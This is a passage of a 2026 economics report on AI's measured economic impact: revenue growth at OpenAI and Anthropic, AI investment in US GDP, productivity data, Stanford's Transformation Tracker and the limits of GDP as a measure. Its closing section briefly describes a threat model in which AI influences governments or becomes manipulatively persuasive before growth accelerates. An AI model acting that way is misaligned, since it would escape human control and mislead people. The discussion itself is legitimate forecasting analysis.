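Executives surveyed for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) said AI had made their firms more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. The gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. Task-based estimates count only cost savings, so they could miss some of this benefit.

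### What customers pay

Light use by most firms hasn't prevented very fast growth in revenue. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, track the combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year:

| Date | Combined run-rate revenue, billion dollars | Growth since the previous date, as a yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | 2.1 | |
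| Start of 2025 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| Start of 2026 | 30 | 4.7 |
| August 2026 | 105 | 7.5 |

They attribute the acceleration in 2026 largely to coding agents, which became much more useful around the end of 2025. This helps explain how revenue can grow quickly while adoption stays shallow. Allen notes that heavy use in a few fields, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the investment in AI. By September 2026, about 250 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $10 million in revenue over the previous year.

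Anthropic reported in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that its run-rate revenue was $81 billion at the end of October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), the company calculates this figure from 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions. Its actual revenue was $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year, including $17 billion in the third quarter. The run-rate is much higher because it is based on the latest and best month, extended over a full year.

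The best available figure for OpenAI is "over $40 billion", from August. Adding this to Anthropic's figure gives at least $121 billion. But when a customer buys access through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full price as revenue, while OpenAI records only its own share, so the two figures overstate Anthropic's size relative to OpenAI's.

Companies of this size have rarely grown as fast as Anthropic, whose run-rate revenue rose from $9 billion to $81 billion in ten months. In October 2025 Epoch AI looked for American companies that had grown from about $10 billion to $100 billion in yearly revenue within a decade, and found seven. The fastest, Tesla and Meta, took seven years.

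Anthropic's revenue growth may already be slowing. Its run-rate revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Between the end of July and the end of October, it rose from a reported $65 billion to $81 billion, a pace that would multiply it by about 2.4 over a full year (calculated).

### Extending the curve

World GDP is about $110 trillion a year, so $121 billion is 0.11 percent of it. If revenue tripled every year, the time it would take to reach 10 percent, or $11 trillion, would be

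log(11,000 ÷ 121) ÷ log(3) = 4.1 years

That would be around the end of 2030. Starting from the whole generative AI market, which You and Bye estimated at nearly $200 billion in August, would bring the date forward by less than six months, because tripling quickly makes up for a difference of that size.

The growth rate matters much more. You and Bye consider what would happen if AI companies matured as earlier technology companies did, with revenue tripling, then doubling, then growing by 50 percent a year and finally by 20 to 30 percent. The next table compares steady tripling with a version of that path in which each of the first three rates lasts one year and growth then stays at 25 percent. It keeps world GDP at today's level (calculated):

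| Late in the year | Tripling every year, billion dollars | Percent of world GDP | Slowing growth, billion dollars | Percent of world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 121 | 0.11 | 121 | 0.11 |
| 2027 | 363 | 0.33 | 363 | 0.33 |
| 2028 | 1,090 | 1.0 | 726 | 0.7 |
| 2029 | 3,270 | 3.0 | 1,090 | 1.0 |
| 2030 | 9,800 | 8.9 | 1,360 | 1.2 |
| 2032 | 88,200 | 80 | 2,130 | 1.9 |

The two paths are identical for the first year, so revenue in 2027 couldn't show which one the companies are on. You and Bye don't consider continued tripling a reasonable forecast. They think the growth so far may have been a series of spurts, each starting when AI becomes useful for a new kind of work and fading as customers adopt it. ChatGPT's launch raised OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold in 2023, but revenue only tripled the next year. For revenue to keep tripling, AI companies would need more spurts, for instance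 from agents that can handle large projects or office work outside programming.

If models stopped improving, revenue would still grow for a while because many potential customers have barely started using them. You and Bye estimate that if combined revenue exceeded $300 billion in 2027, AI would eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if its abilities stopped improving then. A trillion dollars is about 1 percent of today's world GDP.

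### From revenue to output

Even an accurate revenue forecast wouldn't show how much AI adds to the economy. Suppose a law firm pays people $100 to review contracts. If it switches to an AI service that also charges $100, AI revenue rises by $100 but the firm saves nothing. If the service charges $20, AI revenue rises by $20, the firm saves $80, and the people who did the reviews can do other work. AI revenue can therefore be higher when the economic gain is smaller. It also excludes the benefits people get from free chatbots.

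Revenue also includes what AI companies pay their suppliers. At the end of September, Anthropic had commitments of about $71 billion due over the next 12 months, equal to 87 percent of its October run-rate. Nearly all of its commitments are for computing capacity and related infrastructure. Much of what customers pay Anthropic therefore becomes other companies' revenue, and Anthropic's value added is far smaller than its sales.

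Adding up the revenue of toolmakers, AI developers and cloud providers would count some of the same money several times. The newsletter Exponential View tried to remove these overlaps and estimated revenue of about $175 billion for the whole generative AI industry in June 2026.

### A ceiling for present abilities

Epoch AI made a rough estimate in October 2025 of how much AI companies could earn without a major advance in AI's abilities. It assumed that people could do about 20 percent of the world's work, by value, remotely. If AI made that work 10 percent more productive and AI companies captured 10 percent of the gain, their revenue would be

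$110 trillion × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.10 = $220 billion a year

A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic together had already reached more than half of this figure, and the whole generative AI market was close to it. Perhaps AI has made remote work more than 10 percent more productive, or AI companies keep more than a tenth of the gain. Customers may also be paying for tools in the hope of gains they haven't achieved yet. Revenue alone doesn't show which of these explanations are right.

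The next table varies both assumptions (calculated). It shows yearly revenue in trillions of dollars.

| Rise in the productivity of remote work | AI companies keep 10 percent of the gain | 30 percent | 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 30 percent | 0.7 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 100 percent | 2.2 | 6.6 | 11.0 |

AI revenue reaches 10 percent of today's world GDP, or $11 trillion, only if AI doubles the productivity of all remote work and AI companies keep half of the gain. Competition would make it difficult to keep that much, because a rival with a similar model can offer a lower price. If AI companies kept only a tenth, they would have to add $110 trillion of output to earn the same revenue, as much as the whole world produces now. Revenue of $11 trillion by 2030 would therefore probably require AI that replaces remote workers or does much of the world's physical work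 as well.

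## National statistics and the search for a break in growth

If AI companies earned $11 trillion a year, it would be obvious in national statistics. US real GDP growth has already picked up, from an annual rate of 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 4.3 percent in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). But part of that growth comes from companies building data centres, which raises GDP whether or not AI ever does much work in them.

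Building AI raises investment immediately. Using AI lets the same workers and machines produce more, so it should appear as faster productivity growth. By late 2026, the effect of building AI was large, but the effect of using it was still hard to find.

### How a data centre enters GDP

Statisticians can add up GDP by type of spending:

GDP = consumer spending + investment + government spending + exports − imports

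Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre in Ohio: $60 million on chips and servers from Asia and $40 million on American construction and equipment. Investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $60 million, and GDP rises by $40 million. BEA (2026) calls imports "a subtraction in the calculation of GDP". Statisticians subtract the $60 million because it is already included in investment but wasn't produced in the United States, not because buying abroad makes a country poorer.

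Spending also has to keep rising to keep adding to growth. If the company builds an identical data centre the next year, GDP is no higher than before, so the new data centre adds nothing to growth. The five largest builders are forecast to spend 2.4 percent of US GDP in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027, up from 1.2 percent in 2025. If half of that money bought American output, it would add about 0.6 percentage points to growth in 2026 and 0.5 points in 2027 (calculated). Holding spending at 3.4 percent would then add almost nothing in 2028, and cutting it back to the 2026 level of 2.4 percent would subtract half a point.

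Some of the extra spending reflects higher prices, which real GDP adjusts for. Carollo and colleagues report that memory chips and other direct inputs to data centres have become more expensive, and that AI has pushed prices up enough to raise headline inflation.

### One-fifth, one-third or 65 percent

Published estimates of AI's share of US growth more than tripled within a year. Wachter and Wachter cite the lowest estimate, one-fifth of growth in the year to late 2025, from the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reports an estimate that the consultancy Oxford Economics gave *The Wall Street Journal*. The investment firm Apollo gives the highest estimate in *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*.

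| Estimate | Period | AI's share of growth | Percentage points | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pantheon | Year to the fourth quarter of 2025 | One-fifth of 2.2 percent | 0.4 (calculated) | AI investment |
| Oxford Economics | Mid-2026 | About one-third | About 0.7, if growth was 2.2 percent (calculated) | AI-related developments, apparently including spending by people whose shares have risen |
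| Apollo | Three quarters, probably the first three of 2026 | 65 percent of about 2 percent | 1.3, or 1.7 at a yearly rate (calculated) | AI investment, mainly software and computers |

Oxford Economics' figure seems to be the broadest. The *Journal* named three ways AI supports growth: technology companies' spending, the construction of data centres, and a rise in share prices that makes households feel richer. The third could disappear in a week if share prices fell.

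Apollo's 2 percent is total growth over the three quarters, not a yearly rate. Official estimates at the time put growth in the first three quarters of 2026 at yearly rates of 2.1, 2.2 and 3.4 percent, or about 1.9 percent in total (calculated). On November 25, after Apollo published, the BEA raised the third-quarter rate to 4.3 percent, which brings the total to about 2.1 percent. If AI's contribution stayed at 1.3 percentage points, it would be about 60 percent of that growth. The BEA also revised business investment upward, so AI's contribution may have grown too.

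Imports make a much bigger difference than the revision. The official tables include imported equipment in the contribution from investment and subtract imports as a separate item. An estimate that adds up investment alone therefore includes chips made in other countries in AI's contribution to growth. If imports made up half of the 1.3 points, AI's share of growth over the three quarters would fall to about 30 percent (calculated).

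Official figures for the third quarter of 2025 show a much smaller contribution than any of the three estimates. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), information processing equipment, including computers and servers, added 0.16 percentage points to growth in that quarter. Software, research and other intellectual property added about 0.30 points (calculated from the other items). Even if all of this investment had been for AI, it would have accounted for about a tenth of that quarter's growth of roughly 4.4 percent. Net exports added far more, at 1.59 points. GDP can therefore grow strongly in a quarter for reasons that have little to do with AI, and AI's share of growth can jump simply because the rest of the economy slows.

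None of these estimates shows how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan Chase, told the *Journal* that AI may be squeezing out other activity, since data centres use land, materials and builders that other projects could have used. Housing investment fell at a 3.3 percent rate in the third quarter of 2026. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, blames data centres for crowding out home building, while Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, blames high mortgage rates. Both could be right, because heavy borrowing for data centres may push up interest rates. But housing investment had fallen in six of the last seven quarters, including this one, so the latest drop is weak evidence for either explanation.

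### What drove growth in the third quarter

The first estimate for the third quarter already showed investment in information processing equipment growing at a 37.4 percent rate and software at 9.6 percent. For the revised quarter, 牛 (2026), in *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*, a Chinese financial news report, gives growth rates of 4.2 percent for consumer spending and 12 percent for business and housing investment together. It also reports that net exports subtracted 3.21 percentage points. Multiplying the growth rates by each item's share of GDP gives a rough breakdown:

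| Third quarter of 2026 | Contribution to growth, percentage points (calculated) |
|---|---|
| Consumer spending | 2.9 |
| Business and housing investment | 2.1 |
| Net exports | −3.2 |
| Inventories and government (the remainder) | 2.5 |
| Total | 4.3 |

Consumer spending contributed more than all investment combined. The remainder is unusually large, possibly because the net-export figure is too negative or because many imported goods went into inventory. Servers that a company has bought but not yet installed can count as inventory, which would raise the remainder, while importing them lowers net exports.

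Business investment in equipment, software and research together added about 2 points to growth in the quarter (calculated from the same report). Apollo's estimate for AI alone is equivalent to 1.7 points a year. Apollo must therefore be counting a lot of equipment and software as AI, unless other business investment was shrinking or AI investment was stronger earlier in the year.

*Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) also reports that sales to American consumers and businesses grew at a 5.8 percent rate. Economists often prefer this measure because it leaves out volatile items such as trade and inventories. It can mislead during an AI boom because it includes spending on imported chips without subtracting the imports. The forecasts Chinn cites put fourth-quarter growth in both GDP and these sales at 2.9 percent.

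One quarter is too short a period to judge by. The chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows growth of only 0.2 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025. Average growth from that quarter through the third quarter of 2026 was about 2.2 percent (calculated), roughly half the latest quarter's rate. Revisions can also be as large as the effect economists are looking for. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.5 percent, and a month later its *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) raised the figure to 2.2 percent.

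### Productivity so far

Apollo credits AI spending with most of the growth in 2026, yet another of its notes is titled *No Signs of AI in the Productivity Data*. The two are compatible because spending on building AI can add to growth even if the use of AI has no visible effect on productivity.

In a Federal Reserve staff review, Carollo and colleagues similarly find that AI's effect on economy-wide productivity has been small so far. US productivity growth has risen in recent years, but most of the increase came before generative AI spread. They still think large and lasting effects are likely and that most of the transition is yet to come.

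The latest figures fit that view. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. This is faster than the 1.5 percent a year of the 2010s but at the low end of the range for the past two years. If AI were speeding up productivity growth, the rate should be rising.

Small effects would be very hard to detect, though. Suppose chance events typically push yearly productivity growth one percentage point above or below its trend. Averaging over several years reduces this noise, but slowly. The table shows how many years of data it would take for AI's extra growth to be twice the typical error, using the gains in Anthropic's scenarios and assuming that each year's error is independent (calculated):

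| Scenario | Extra TFP growth, percentage points a year | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.12 | About 280 |
| Substantial | 0.51 | About 15 |
| Extreme | 2.10 | 1 |

The absence of a break in productivity is therefore good evidence that an extreme scenario is not already under way, but almost no evidence against gains of the size Acemoglu or Arnon expect. Economists may never be able to confirm gains that small from national data alone.

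### Brynjolfsson's reading of 2025

Erik Brynjolfsson, director of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, thinks the benefits of businesses' earlier investment in AI have begun to show up in US productivity statistics. In a *Financial Times* article in February 2026, he estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice its average rate over the previous decade. The government had just cut its count of new jobs by about 400,000 while output still seemed to be growing strongly, so fewer people than expected had apparently produced just as much.

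His case relied partly on early estimates that the economy was growing at a 3.7 percent rate in the fourth quarter. Brown's chart now shows 0.2 percent for that quarter, which makes output at the end of 2025 about 0.9 percent lower than the faster rate would have produced (calculated). The effect on the full-year average is smaller, so productivity may still have grown faster than usual. But a single year of 2.7 percent productivity growth wouldn't be a break in the trend, and the job figures can't show whether AI was the cause.

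Data for individual industries support him better. St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) compares output per worker in publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing with output per worker in the whole economy:

| Growth in output per worker, percent a year | Information sector | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| Average, 2010–2026 | 7.7 | 1.2 |
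| Second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | 13.7 | 2.2 |

The sector employs only 1.8 percent of workers, but each produces about four times as much as the average worker, so the sector accounts for roughly 7 percent of output at 2017 prices (calculated from the base values of the St. Louis Fed's graph). If the sector had grown at its usual pace, productivity growth across the economy would have been about 0.4 percentage points lower. That difference is nearly half the gap between the latest economy-wide figure and its average since 2010.

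It is less clear that people in the sector work faster because they use AI. Output per worker also rises when each worker has more equipment, and data centres have a lot of equipment and few staff. The sector also includes companies that rent out computing power, so some of its growth comes from supplying AI to other businesses. If those businesses were using AI to produce much more, productivity growth should also speed up in industries that mainly buy AI, such as law, finance and health care.

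### Nordhaus's tests

A break in growth should also change how an economy divides its income and what kinds of machines it owns. In 2021 the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus proposed tests for an approaching "economic singularity", which he defined as the point at which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth rise rapidly. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists six:

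- Capital can easily replace labour.
- Productivity growth is rising.
- The capital share of income is rising.
- Capital is growing faster than output, perhaps at an accelerating rate.
- Information technology makes up a rising share of capital.
- A rising amount of productivity growth is missing from the national accounts.

Nordhaus concluded at the time that "the economic singularity is not near". He derived his tests from the growth models described earlier, in which machines can do every job and nearly all income eventually goes to capital.

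The Stanford lab uses the tests of productivity, the capital share and information technology. It leaves out the test of how easily capital replaces labour because the estimates are hard to keep up to date and to interpret. It also leaves out the test of growth that the national accounts miss, because nobody regularly measures that growth.

The omission of the ratio of capital to output is more interesting, because the lab thinks the ratio could move either way. Companies may first build a lot of equipment that produces little, which raises the ratio. Later each machine may produce more and more, which lowers it. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, capital ends up 56 percent above its no-AI path by 2030 and GDP 32 percent above, so the ratio is about 18 percent higher (calculated). In the AK model, by contrast, growth accelerates when *A*, which is output divided by capital, rises, so the ratio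 falls. A falling ratio could therefore mean either that a failed investment boom is unwinding or that explosive growth is approaching.

### Twelve indicators

To the three tests it kept, the lab added measures of output, interest rates, energy and supply chains, for a total of 12 indicators. All of them cover only the United States. The lab first called the project the Takeoff Tracker and later renamed it the Transformation Tracker. These are the ratings of July 1, 2026:

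| Indicator | Rating | The lab's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share of income | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
| Software and research as a share of business assets | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
| Information processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to the level of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and research | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
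| Growth of electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above average |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | High, but not decisively outside its past range |
| Growth of output | Neutral | Around its average |
| TFP growth | Neutral | No break |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break |
| Growth of energy consumption | Neutral | Around its average |
| Capital share along the supply chain, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
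| Capital share along the supply chain, highest of any industry | Neutral | Flat, and below an earlier peak |

In June, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* rated two indicators strong, three mild and seven neutral. By July, only the rating for the real interest rate had changed, from neutral to mild. Expectations of faster growth can raise that rate, but so can inflation and government borrowing. The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation. Philip Trammell, who works on the tracker and co-wrote the review of growth theory cited throughout this report, says economy-wide data still show little sign of a rapid wave of automation.

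The two supply-chain indicators come closest to testing whether machines can build machines. Suppose a factory sells a product for $100. It pays $20 to workers and $30 to owners of capital, and spends $50 on parts. If its suppliers pay 60 percent of that $50 to owners of capital, capital receives $60 in total, or 60 percent of the price. At 100 percent, nobody in the supply chain would be working for pay. Capital's share has hardly changed for electronics in US data, but those data could miss a change that began in Asia, where manufacturers produce most AI chips.

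Growth in output, TFP and labour productivity would show directly that AI was making the economy more productive, and all three indicators are rated neutral. The four indicators rated mild cover equipment, software, electricity and interest rates, which would rise in an investment boom even if AI disappointed.

The rating for information processing equipment also depends on prices, because the Stanford Digital Economy Lab values equipment at its current replacement cost. When memory chips become more expensive, the equipment share rises even if no one installs another server. The lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) shows that this share fell from 2000 to 2015 and has since recovered, but even with the present building boom it has only returned to its level around the time of the dot-com bubble.

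### How the lab decides what counts as strong

The lab wants to separate real changes from the ordinary ups and downs of each series. Its method has four steps:

1. It fits a straight-line trend to each indicator, usually from 1997 to 2019, and allows errors to persist. If a series is above its trend this quarter, it will probably still be above it next quarter.
2. It uses the fitted model to simulate many possible histories and fits the model again to each. This allows for uncertainty about the trend itself.
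3. It simulates the years after 2019 as if the trend had stopped in 2010, so that the simulated values centre on the 2010 level.
4. It compares the latest one-year average with the simulations. A value at or above the 80th percentile is mild evidence, and one at or above the 95th is strong. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as evidence against a transformation.

The lab first converts each share *p* into the logarithm of *p*/(1−*p*). A rise from 90 to 95 percent then counts nearly four times as much as a rise from 50 to 55 percent (calculated), which makes sense because a share cannot exceed 100 percent.

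The choice of 2010 in the third step largely determines the results. A series that was already rising before 2019 and kept rising at the same rate would be well above its 2010 level by 2026, and the lab would count that as evidence. If σ is the typical spread of the simulated values, the 95th percentile is about 1.6σ above the centre. Over 16 years, any series that rises by more than 0.1σ a year will reach that percentile without any change in its trend (calculated). By the lab's own description, both indicators with strong ratings are of this kind.

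The lab deliberately counts a continuing trend as evidence, since explosive growth would require the capital share to keep rising. That is a reasonable view of what must happen eventually, but it doesn't help detect when something new begins. In the four decades after 1980, roughly four percentage points of US income shifted from labour to capital. At that pace, capital's share would take about 600 years to rise from 40 to 100 percent (calculated). A test for a break would compare the latest values with the old trend extended to 2026, and both strong ratings might then become neutral.

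Testing 12 indicators at once can also produce false alarms. If the indicators were independent and none had a trend, there would be a 46 percent chance that at least one reached the 95th percentile and a 12 percent chance that at least two did (calculated). Two strong ratings alone would therefore not be very surprising.

In July, six of the 12 indicators were at or above the 80th percentile, compared with an average of 2.4 expected by chance. If the indicators were independent, the probability of six or more would be only about 2 percent. But they overlap, so a few underlying changes can move many of them together. For example, software enters two of them, and companies that build more data centres use more electricity and borrow more money. Old trends and an investment boom are enough to explain all six high readings.

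### Labour's share of income

Statisticians can also measure an economy by its gross domestic income, which adds up the income and costs that arise in producing goods and services, while GDP adds up spending on them (Bloomberg, 2026). Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the *International Business Times*. This puts 2026 on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which their share is below half.

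The figure leaves out what self-employed people earn, which is probably one reason it is so far below the 60 percent labour share in Anthropic's model. Changes in the labour share are easier to compare than its level. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, the share falls by about 0.15 percentage points a year in the modest case, one point a year in the substantial case and almost four points a year in the extreme one (calculated). A slow decline over many decades could also produce a record low, so a share below 50 percent would be weak evidence of AGI by itself. A fall of several percentage points within two years would be very hard to explain without something like AGI.

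Labour's share of income can also fall while AI is still being built, because chipmakers earn large profits from the building boom even if their customers don't replace any workers. Corporate profits rose by $384 billion in the second quarter and $206 billion in the third, according to 牛's report. If these are yearly rates, as is usual in US statistics, they add up to nearly 2 percent of GDP (calculated).

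Short-lived equipment has a similar effect. Gross domestic income counts the money companies need to replace worn-out machines as income from capital. Chips and servers worth $1 trillion that lose a quarter of their value each year must earn $250 billion a year, about 0.8 percent of US GDP (calculated), just to cover that loss. The capital share would rise even if the owners earned nothing beyond that.

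High profits also began before AI was in wide use. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that profit margins outside finance had narrowed during 2025 but were still well above their levels from the 1950s to the pandemic. To attribute the latest fall in labour's share to automation, economists would need to show that the fall is concentrated in industries where AI has taken over work.

### Korinek's signs of approaching AGI

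National statistics can reveal AGI only after it has started to change the economy. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) suggested watching four earlier kinds of evidence: research breakthroughs, the performance of new products, the use of AI at work, and financial markets.

He considered it especially important whether AI could automate AI research. His examples of breakthroughs in 2024 included systems that solved mathematics problems at the level of an Olympiad silver medallist. Two years later, Carollo and colleagues cited OpenAI's resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Products have also improved quickly, rising from 2.5 to 41 percent on the Remote Labor Index. AI use at work has spread widely but remains light.

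Evidence from financial markets is mixed. Korinek expected heavy investment in AI, higher share prices, and interest rates that rise along with expected growth. Investment and share prices have risen sharply, but real interest rates are only moderately high. He warned that markets are noisy and prone to booms and busts.

Korinek's list of four signs has no thresholds, so it can't establish that AGI has arrived, and none of the signs measures how much AI adds to output. The list is still useful alongside Stanford's tracker. Most of Korinek's signs had moved a long way by late 2026, while the tracker's direct measures of growth had not moved at all. One would expect this early in a transformation, but also if AI's abilities were growing quickly while other tasks held back the economy.

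### Which series should move first

Moll and Imas expect AI to affect GDP with "long and variable lags", a phrase Milton Friedman used about monetary policy. The order in which the data series move is easier to predict than the timing, because companies must buy equipment before anyone can use it, and businesses must use AI for some time before total output responds.

| Expected order | Series | Latest reading | What else could explain it |
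|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Investment in computers, and imports of chips | Equipment investment growing at a 37 percent rate | A bubble |
| 2 | Electricity generation | Growing slightly faster than average | Weather, electric cars |
| 3 | Hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI | Employment falling 3.8 percent a year | Remote work, weak hiring in general |
| 4 | Productivity in industries that use AI heavily | Up 13.7 percent in the information sector | More equipment per worker |
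| 5 | Productivity in the whole economy | Up 2.1 percent in a year | An upturn that began before generative AI |
| 6 | Labour's share of income | Record low | A decline that began decades ago |
| 7 | Capital share along whole supply chains | Flat | |

The Stanford lab calculated the hiring figure from the payroll records of 25,000 firms. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by 3.8 percent a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and risen by 2 percent a year in the least exposed. Employment across all ages grew by 1.1 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and 2 percent in the least exposed. Firms can stop hiring beginners long before they reorganize or lay people off, so AI's effects should appear early in this series.

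Economists dispute the cause. A Danish study that the lab cites found the same pattern by age, but found no link to whether firms encouraged their staff to use AI. Another study attributed the decline in junior hiring to remote work. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4 percent of employment in the lab's sample, so even a large effect on them would barely change the national total.

GDP growth has no fixed place in this order, because building AI and using it can push growth in opposite directions. Suppose that in 2028 AI starts to raise productivity growth by half a percentage point a year, just as companies cut their spending on data centres from 3.4 to 2.4 percent of GDP. If half of that spending bought American output, the two effects would cancel out. Anyone watching only GDP growth would miss the start of AI-driven growth, even though productivity in the industries that use AI would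 already be rising.

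## What GDP can miss

AI could transform an economy without causing a visible break in GDP growth, even if statisticians recorded every purchase correctly. GDP growth is an average across many products, weighted by spending, so a product counts for less once people spend less on it. GDP also leaves out most of what people gain from free services. If growth does speed up, it may do so only after AI has changed who holds power.

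### How statisticians combine different goods

Real GDP growth weights each product by its share of spending, so the result depends on which year's prices are used to calculate the shares. Boston University (2024) gives a textbook example in which the same economy grows by 20 percent at one year's prices and 25 percent at another's. US statisticians use a compromise, the Fisher index, which multiplies the two growth factors and takes the square root. In this example, √(1.20 × 1.25) is about 1.225, or growth of about 22.5 percent. The statisticians use weights from two adjacent years and link the yearly results into a chain, according to BEA's *Glossary*.

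The United States adopted this method in 1996, as the Federal Reserve economist Whelan describes. Prices from a single base year soon become irrelevant for goods such as computers. BEA gives the example of measuring 2003 investment at 1996 computer prices, which were far higher.

Chaining solves that problem, but it also means that a spectacular increase in one good can almost disappear from the total. Suppose people spend 5 percent of their money on professional advice. Over ten years AI makes advice a thousand times more plentiful, while the output of everything else grows by 2 percent a year. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, as in Anthropic's model, each doubling of advice relative to other goods cuts its relative price to a quarter, so its share of spending roughly halves. The Fisher method then gives (calculated):

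| Year | Growth in advice, percent | Advice as a share of spending at the start of the year, percent | Measured GDP growth, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 100 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 100 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.01 | 2.0 |

After ten years GDP is 30 percent higher, compared with 22 percent if advice had grown no faster than everything else. The economy would be 51 times as large if it were measured at first-year prices.

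The 30 percent figure is much closer to the truth. People with these preferences would value a thousand times as much advice and 22 percent more of everything else about as much as 28 percent more of both, because they don't have much use for that much advice. Philip Trammell makes the same point with another example. If the oceans turned into orange juice, output measured at the old price of juice would rise enormously, but people on the beach would gain only free orange juice.

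### When automation brings new goods

Measured growth is low in that example because AI transforms only one kind of work. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) shows that measured growth could also be low after machines can make everything.

His imaginary economy produces a single good, and output grows by 2 percent a year. A breakthrough then automates all production and makes a second good possible. For about 14 years the economy's capacity to make either good grows by 30 percent a year. People prefer the new good to more of the old one, so they put all the extra capacity into it, and they end up with 66 units of the new good for every unit of the old.

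After that, output of the old good doubles every year, while the economy gets no better at making the new one. The old good accounts for only 1/67 of spending, so GDP grows by 1/67 of 100 percent, or about 1.5 percent a year.

| Measured growth, percent a year | If only the old good existed | With the new good |
|---|---|---|
| Before the breakthrough | 2 | 2 |
| The next 14 years | 30 | 30 |
| After that | 100 | 1.5 |

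The new good makes people much better off, and they could always refuse to buy it. Yet measured growth ends up lower than before automation.

The result depends on assumptions Trammell chose. Each time the quantity of the old good doubles, an extra unit is worth half as much, while an extra unit of the new good is always worth the same. If the economy had kept getting better at making the new good, growth would have stayed high. One critic objected that the slowdown comes from people's preferences and has little to do with automation, so the past should be a reasonable guide. Trammell replied that the technology that automates production may also create goods people would never otherwise have made, so automation and these new goods could easily arrive together. He considers this a neglected reason to expect slow growth, but not a very strong one.

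In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) accepts that GDP is a good guide for comparing countries in the same year, or one country in different years. But he thinks it is a poor guide for choosing between possible futures.

In one of his examples, food is the only product, and its output grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents string quartets, and the number of performances grows by 1 percent a year. As food becomes abundant, people spend more and more of their money on music, and GDP growth falls towards 1 percent. If the quartets later disappeared, GDP would be lower than if nobody had invented them, even though people would have the same amount of food. Two economies with identical output can therefore have different real GDP because of their histories.

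This can't happen if everyone has the same preferences and spends money in the same proportions at every level of income. Many growth models make these assumptions, although real people's spending proportions change with income. For example, a billionaire spends a smaller share on basic food than someone who is starving.

Trammell suspects that the same mechanism helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady. Anyone with an internet connection can have unlimited copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, but people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. Researchers must also divide their effort among more and more products. Horii (2024), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, reaches a related result with a model in which a constant number of new goods appears each year and measured GDP can keep growing without exponential growth in the quantity, quality or variety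 of goods. If real economies work this way, the long, steady growth of American incomes is weaker evidence of steady technological progress than it seems.

None of this makes explosive GDP growth unlikely. Trammell's central case for a fully automated economy is growth one million to ten million times today's rate. He bases this partly on how fast living things can multiply, since some octopuses can have 250,000 offspring a year. But he sees about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human contact, permanently limits GDP first. Overall, he gives even odds that growth never exceeds ten times its present rate. If the present rate is about 3 percent, ten times that is 30 percent, the usual threshold for explosive growth.

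### Could decisive changes come first?

AI researchers have often used GDP to define how soon and how fast AI will change the world. Ajeya Cotra has described transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if everyone who could profit from it used it. Paul Christiano has defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within four years (growth of about 19 percent a year) before it first doubles within one year.

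The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that GDP is the wrong basis for such definitions. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to prevent a disaster caused by AI, and he thinks this could easily come before GDP accelerates.

To raise world output, companies have to design products, build factories and make AI cheap enough to replace many workers. But influencing a government might take only one very capable system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Rival governments might also keep their best AI to themselves, so it would add little to output. Or AI might become so persuasive that people can no longer agree on what is happening.

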